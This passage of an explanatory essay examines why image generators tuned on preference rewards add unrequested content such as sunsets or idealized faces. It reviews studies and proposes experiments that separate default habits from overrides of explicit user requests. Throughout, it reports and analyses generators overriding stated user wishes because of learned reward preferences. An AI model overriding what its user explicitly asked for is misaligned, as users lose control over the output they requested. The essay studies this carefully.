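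It is less clear how much the constraint reward helped. On strict prompts, it added 5.3 points according to Gemini but only 0.4 according to GPT-5.4. When PickScore replaced the preference reward, it added 0.4 points according to Gemini and 7.4 according to GPT-5.4. (The paper's text gives gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini, which don't match its table.) On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the gain was 0.7 points. Results for a second generator, Ideogram 4, were more encouraging, with gains of 15.2 and 4.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be chance.

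People on the Arena website also preferred the tuned models. FLUX.2 dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the three rewards, and to 1,202 for the averaged model. These ratings don't show what the constraint contributed, because the researchers didn't enter a version without it. The ratings also come from the website whose votes trained the preference reward.

The paper gives only example pictures and doesn't report whether additions became less common. One example shows why the faithfulness reward may need something to balance it. The prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on preference and faithfulness also drew a solid wooden toy horse on the table. The researchers suggest that a model can score higher by adding objects that make the requested ideas easier to recognize. This is over-realization, similar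 to how some automatic scores favour a picture with a real tiger in it. With the constraint reward, the pictures shown have fewer such extras.

Hong and colleagues found that rewards for matching the prompt made scenes simpler, which seems to contradict this. But they trained on those rewards alone or alongside HPS, with a much smaller generator. Ban and colleagues also found that rewarding only faithfulness to the prompt removed detail, so the extra objects may appear only when a generator is also rewarded for looks.

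Ban and colleagues could measure the change fairly easily by reporting how often the original and tuned models pass the question about unrequested things. They would need to make the pictures from the users' own prompts, because in their tests a rewriter expanded every prompt first. The official instructions for FLUX.2's rewriter are to add lighting and surroundings, and to supply wording for anything that would normally carry text, such as a sign. Changing the image model's rewards wouldn't stop a rewriter from adding these things to the prompt.

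Even if the penalty works, it probably won't affect a prompt as short as "a beach". The researchers found that applying the constraint to every prompt could turn a background plain white, and they regard some additions as legitimate, such as a woman or flowers in an Impressionist picture of a country road. They class short prompts such as "cat in red moccasins" as "open" and don't apply the constraint reward to them. Under the same rule, a generator could add a sunset, a boat or both to a beach without penalty.

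## Whether additions show a learned taste

When a generator puts a sunset over beach after beach, it is tempting to say that it has a taste of its own, and that this taste isn't the user's. The argument for saying so has four premises:

1. The addition recurs with different seeds and different prompts.
2. Neither the prompt, the scene nor a prompt rewriter requires it.
3. It becomes more common when training favours attractive pictures.
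4. It persists when the user asks for the opposite.

Training has therefore taught the system to rank pictures differently from how the user would. That ranking is the system's learned preference, and how a particular person wants the picture to look is an intended preference.

The argument for a learned taste fails at its first step for the joke on the road sign, because there is only one picture of it. The sunset is a better case, but a picture of a beach has to have some kind of light, so the argument must rest on how often the generator chooses a sunset. It also has to rule out a less interesting explanation for each of its premises.

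### Common, conventional or rewritten

A sunset can recur because sunsets are common in the training images. In the invented collection, 24% of the beach pictures show one, and ideal guidance at strength 3 raises that to 92% without any training on beauty. This explanation could be tested by running an early version of Stable Diffusion without guidance and comparing the share of sunsets in its beach pictures with the share in the beach images it was trained on. Frequency is enough to explain the sunsets if the two shares match, but something else has contributed if the generated share is much higher.

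Convention determines whether the scene requires a sunset. Beaches on holiday posters are usually sunny or golden, and an illustrator might regard that light as part of the job. A prompt with another purpose, such as "a beach, for a textbook page on coastal erosion", would test this. The sunsets should become rare if they come from the conventions of posters, so convention is a poor explanation if they stay.

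Developers can also train rewriters on how the pictures look. Lee and colleagues rewarded theirs partly for the quality of the resulting images, and included checks against "clearly unprompted" content. They warn that a rewriter trained this way can settle on a single high-scoring house style. To prevent this, they also rewarded variety among the pictures from one prompt. They report, without giving figures, that variety shrank quickly when this reward was too small. If they are right, the words "golden hour" in a rewrite may themselves come from a reward for attractive pictures. Switching off the rewriter would then show that the addition didn't come from the image model, but not that the product as a whole has no learned taste for it.

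### Isolating the training

An experiment can show that training for attractiveness makes an addition more common only if it changes that training and little else, and few experiments do. The comparison between tuning on PickScore and tuning on GenEval comes close, and a study of faces adds to it. The prompt "a face" doesn't specify how attractive the face should be, just as a prompt for a beach may not specify the light, so the generator has to supply that detail.

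Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced this choice from people's votes to finished pictures. They had 47 participants rank faces in sets of four and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked only about image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Attractive people may also have better photographs, so some participants could have been responding to the lighting.

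The researchers then edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results with several models. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences, at 0.49 to 0.68. It wasn't among the five strongest correlations for the two controls, CLIP and the LAION predictor.

Finally, they tuned two generators on preference scores. As training went on, the faces from both scored higher on a program that rates attractiveness, and they became younger and more often female. One of the generators draws only faces and takes no prompt, so a misread prompt can't explain its change.

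This is good evidence that training on preference scores changes a forced choice, but the scores reward many things besides attractiveness. The researchers' proposed remedy would allow a sharper test. They replace the score $S$ with

$$\hat S = S + kA + m,$$

where $A$ is the attractiveness of the face. They choose $k$ and $m$ so that the new score stays close to the old one but carries as little information about $A$ as possible. For pictures by Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the adjusted score on finished pictures rather than by training a generator with it. Someone could tune one copy of a generator on $S$ and another on $\hat S$. If only the first drifted towards attractive faces, attractiveness would be the cause. For beaches, $A$ could be how much a picture looks like a sunset.

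### Misreading the request

Generators can add things for reasons unrelated to beauty. If a user asks for "a beach without a sunset" and gets a sunset, the generator may only be handling "without" badly. An association can also override a clear request, as when the howling wolf turned a midday scene into night.

Checking whether the same generator can carry out the request when nothing rewards attractive pictures separates a learned taste from a misread prompt. Mannering and colleagues did this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They generated 5,000 faces with each of three models, then searched for starting noise that would produce pictures with higher HPSv2.1 scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Its faces were unattractive before the search, so it hadn't misread the prompt. For SDXL-Turbo, the average rose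 from 0.49 to 0.69. That model may have misread the prompt, since its faces were middling even before the search.

The search changed the noise, not the generator's weights, so the preference that overrode the request belongs to the scorer, HPSv2.1, and not to the generator, PixArt-α. A user of a product that ran this search would see no difference, but the distinction should matter to a researcher because the remedy is to change the scorer. The test with unattractive prompts is better evidence that tuning can build such a preference into a generator itself, because DanceFlux did worse on it than the model it came from.

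The scores Guo and colleagues collected support the same conclusion, since CLIP and BLIP picked the image that matched the prompt for an unattractive image more often than the models trained on preferences did.

### Habits and overrides

A default that gives way to a plain instruction is a habit. If the generator could carry out the instruction but its default wins anyway, that is an override. Counting sunsets for two prompts can tell them apart, provided there is also a version of the generator from before it was tuned for looks (all numbers invented):

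| Generator | "a beach" | "a beach under a flat grey sky at midday" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| B before tuning for looks | 30% | 5% |

Suppose two image generators both add sunsets when the prompt doesn't mention the light. Generator A only has a habit, so it draws grey light when asked. Generator B still draws a sunset in 60 out of 100 pictures when asked for grey light. Before tuning, it did so in only 5, so it could handle the wording, and the tuning must have caused most of the failures. If the earlier version had also failed 60 times, the likely cause would be an association or a misreading of the prompt.

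Only the override is strong evidence of a conflict with the user. A person who types "a beach" may well want a sunset, so the 90% in the first column could be close to what users hope for. When the user asks for a flat grey sky, we can compare the picture with a stated wish. Generator A fulfils that wish, so whatever ordering it has learned puts the grey beach first when someone asks for one.

So the first three premises can show that a system has a learned preference, but the fourth is needed to show that this preference conflicts with the user's. The fourth isn't enough alone, since a stereotype learned from captions can also override a request, as when the requested woman mover came out as a man. The case for a conflicting taste needs an override that appears, or gets much worse, when training favours attractive pictures.

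Guo and colleagues severely criticize aesthetic tuning, but they write that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, as long as it can follow a user's own style when the user specifies one. Such default habits can still do harm. Mannering and colleagues worry that a steady supply of idealized faces could make people less satisfied with their own bodies. That concern is about the effect of millions of pictures on the people who see them, so it would apply even if every generator drew plain faces on request.

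### What "preference" means for a generator

A reward model has a preference between two pictures in the modest sense that it gives one a higher score, just as a chess program ranks positions without caring whether it wins. A generator may have no wants, and the argument doesn't require it to have any.

A generator doesn't publish scores, but tuning leaves a trace in its probabilities. The formula for ideal tuning from the section on votes can be turned round to give

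$$r(x_A,c) - r(x_B,c) = \beta\left[\log\frac{p^*(x_A \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_A \mid c)} - \log\frac{p^*(x_B \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_B \mid c)}\right].$$

The left side is the difference in reward between two pictures. The right side compares how much tuning raised the probability of each. If sunsets go from 24% to 70% of beach pictures, their odds rise by a factor of 7.4, which has a natural logarithm of 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned generator behaves as if a sunset earned 1 point more reward than other light.

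A size calculated like this would be unreliable because real training stops short of the ideal, and outsiders often don't know $\beta$. Knowing whether the odds rose or fell is more useful. If tuning raised the odds of a sunset, the generator has, in effect, learned to rank sunsets above other lighting for that prompt.

This definition also distinguishes preference from frequency. An untuned generator that draws noon more often than evening has only copied the proportions in its training images, and calling that a preference explains nothing more. The word is useful when the same ranking predicts what the generator will do with new subjects, whether they are beaches, mountains or car parks. If tuning made the generator add sunsets to beaches, fog to mountains and nothing in particular to car parks, a list of associations would describe it better.

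### Whose wishes the picture misses

An override goes against one user's wishes, but it may be what another user wanted. Suppose 73 of every 100 people always want a sunset when they type "a beach" and 27 always want midday (invented numbers). One generator always draws the sunset and a rival always draws midday. On a website where people vote between the two, the sunset generator wins 73% of the votes, which would put it about 173 points ahead on the Elo scale such sites use for rankings. It ranks well because it matches most voters, but it always gives the other 27% the wrong picture.

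Guo and colleagues describe the target of this kind of training as an "imaginary, abstract person" with everybody's average preference. That average depends on who votes. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict how particular people would rate a picture, then used it to adjust pictures for different age groups. The versions for younger people had more saturated colours. The researchers infer that general reward models have learned the taste of whichever groups gave most of the votes. This is plausible but goes beyond what they tested, because they adjusted the pictures using the program's predictions and didn't compare the voters behind those reward models.

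People's votes can even reflect something other than what they were asked to judge. People in the face study who were told to judge image quality still favoured attractive faces. When Mannering and colleagues used these people's rankings to simulate a leaderboard, attractive generated faces finished about 117 Elo points above less attractive real photographs, equivalent to winning about two votes in three. When the real photographs had the more attractive faces, the two sets finished almost level, but the gap in attractiveness was much smaller, so this wasn't an exact reversal of the first comparison. Still, a developer who wanted a ranking of image quality would have got something closer to a ranking of attractiveness.

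Additions can also reflect what developers want. OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to show more varied people, whatever the image model tended to draw. Guo and colleagues suspect that companies also avoid gloomy or ugly pictures for reasons of reputation, legal risk or marketing, though they argue this rather than demonstrate it. According to Lee and colleagues, all the votes in the last round of Krea 2's preference training came from people working in house. If Krea 2 favours golden light, that taste is more likely to be the company's than the public's.

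The claim that a system learned the wrong preference is incomplete unless it specifies which person or group the preference is wrong for. Adding a sunset to every beach scene might be wrong for a user who asked for grey light, right for most people who vote on images, and welcome to a developer who wants attractive advertisements.

### A bad signal, or a good one misapplied

An unwanted sunset can come from a training signal that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants faithful pictures but trains the generator on a beauty score that favors evening light whatever the prompt. The generator correctly learns what the score rewards, so it adds a sunset to a beach picture meant for a report on coastal erosion. More training on the same score would make the problem worse.

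The generator can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound signal. Suppose voters saw beaches only in prompts for honeymoon brochures and holiday posters, where they reasonably chose sunsets. They would have chosen plain daylight for an erosion report, but no such prompt came up. The generator learns to associate sunsets with beaches rather than with romantic pictures.

Both generators draw the same sunset for the report, so the picture alone can't show whether the training signal or the generator is at fault. Someone could test this by giving the scorer the report's prompt with both the sunset picture and a plain daylight version. If the sunset scores higher, the signal is bad. If the daylight version scores higher, the signal was good and the generator misapplied it, so the developer should keep the scorer and train on a wider range of prompts.

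The same mistake can happen one step earlier, when a reward model learns from votes. HPSv3 may be an example, since written rules learned from the same votes damaged style less than HPSv3 did. In the face study, by contrast, people's rankings were already biased, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would still favour attractive faces.

### The case for a shared default

A generator has to draw some kind of light even for people who type two words and don't want to think about it, and choosing what most of them like is a service. In the invented case with 73 sunset lovers in 100, a generator that always draws a sunset suits 73% of people. One that draws sunsets in 73% of its pictures, to reflect the range of opinion, suits only

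$$0.73 \times 0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.27 \approx 61\%.$$

A tool that varies its pictures at random to reflect the range of people's tastes disappoints more people than one that always follows the majority. If it shows two pictures, it can suit everybody by making one for the majority and one for the minority.

Guo and colleagues respond to the claim that pleasing the majority is a practical design choice by arguing that it shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience, and that people choose these tools for the control they offer. They compare a generator that makes some styles hard to get to image-editing software that wouldn't blur a photograph. They name Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as generators that combine an attractive default with that control.

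This argument is convincing against overrides but much weaker against habits. If "at midday" reliably produces midday, the minority who want it lose only the few seconds it takes to type. Similarly, nobody minds that the editing software in the comparison opens photographs unblurred, though it would be absurd for it to ignore a command to blur them.

### Krea's case for a narrow taste

Some developers defend and advertise a strong taste. In July 2025, Krea and the German company Black Forest Labs released an open model that Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls "opinionated". The announcement promises users "pleasant surprises" in the form of varied and visually interesting images, which comes close to offering unrequested content as a feature.

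Guo and colleagues report the Krea team's argument that averaging many people's tastes produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. If half the users love grey beaches and half love bright sunsets, a model tuned on their combined votes might learn to draw a pale pink evening that neither half would choose. It seems better to serve one taste well and let other people use another model.

Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* summarizes how the Krea team did this. They wanted a starting model without a fixed look, and Black Forest Labs supplied one with 12 billion parameters. They trained it on hand-picked images and some made by an earlier Krea model, then on their own preference data. They avoided public preference data because it tended to produce symmetrical compositions, soft textures and blandness. The team deliberately narrowed the model's range to the pictures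 they thought worth having, although developers usually consider it a fault when a model's pictures become too alike (mode collapse).

A narrow taste chosen like this is still not the user's, but users can know about it before they choose the model. It also doesn't have to override their prompts. FLUX Krea followed the unattractive prompts better than FLUX.1 dev did, though perhaps for reasons other than its narrow taste.

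Krea has since changed its emphasis. Lee and colleagues present Krea 2 as a way to explore many styles instead of receiving "a single polished default". The company tells customers that a picture involves two decisions, what should be in it and how it should look, and claims that other models make unusual styles look more generic. A user who types only "a beach" has made the first decision and left the second to the model's default style.

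### Fitting pictures to one person

If people's tastes differ, a system could learn each user's. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Their model, PAMELA, predicts a viewer's rating from the image, its prompt, and information about the viewer, including age, gender and past ratings.

To test whether this helps, they had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly and kept whichever version scored best. Six people who had contributed ratings to the training data then compared the pictures without knowing how they had been made:

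| How the prompt was chosen | Elo score |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person voting | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for one of the other five | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

People preferred pictures fitted to their own taste, but only slightly. These pictures had a 27-point lead over pictures fitted to someone else's taste, which means winning about 54% of votes. More strikingly, pictures pushed towards a general score ranked at the bottom, and people liked them less than the originals. A system can therefore aim for average taste and fail to match even that. Maerten and colleagues describe these pictures as oversaturated and generic.

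Predicting a new person's taste is harder. For people whose ratings were not in its training data, PAMELA picked the preferred picture of two 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the viewer. On pairs that divided people, PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what can be predicted about a stranger's taste therefore seems to be shared taste, which supports using common defaults.

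Other methods work from a user's choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that writes out reasons for a person's past choices, infers that person's criteria, and uses them to evaluate new pictures. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines several existing scores and learns how to weight them for each user from a few comparisons. The method predicted about 90% of held-out choices, but a program had made those choices using weighted scores of the same kind. The result shows that the method can recover such weights, but it doesn't show that real people choose this way.

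Personalization doesn't stop additions either. One prompt in Maerten and colleagues' study described concrete walls with fig trees and trailing plants. In two runs for the same person, the rewritten prompt moved the scene to a mystical forest, and one of the two also added golden late-afternoon light. The forest may suit that person's taste, but it wasn't in the original prompt. Someone who loves golden light may still need a picture of a plain beach for a report, and ratings of past pictures don't show what the next one is for.

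Users can also show the system what they want. Krea 2 accepts reference images for style and lets users adjust how much each one influences the result. Lee and colleagues say that a common failure was that the subject of the reference image also appeared in the new picture. For example, a user who supplied a painting of a sunset for its brushwork might also get a sunset.

### Switching the house style off

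The simplest remedy would be to let users reduce aesthetic tuning or turn it off. Guo and colleagues ask developers to offer this, either through the prompt or by sending the request to a different version of the model. They also trained a small add-on for FLUX.1 dev that makes it better at producing unattractive pictures, and they show some successful examples.

Krea publishes two versions of Krea 2 that come close to offering such a choice. It recommends Turbo for fast, "polished" pictures and Raw as a "malleable" base for further training. But Raw is meant more for developers than for people who want a plain picture. Krea advises developers to train their add-ons on Raw and then apply them to Turbo, so the polished model still makes the final pictures. The adjustable beauty score in *LACON* comes closer to offering the choice, although a low score might cause blur or poor composition as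 well as plainer light.

A fair test of any such switch would count sunsets in images generated for "a beach" and for "a beach under a flat grey sky at midday", with the switch on and off. A large drop for the first prompt would mean that the switch changes the model's habit of adding sunsets when the prompt doesn't describe the sky, and a large drop for the second would mean that it makes the model less likely to override the prompt. Some sunsets could remain for either prompt, because even a model with no tuning for looks learned from photographs that people took in the evening and captioned "beach".
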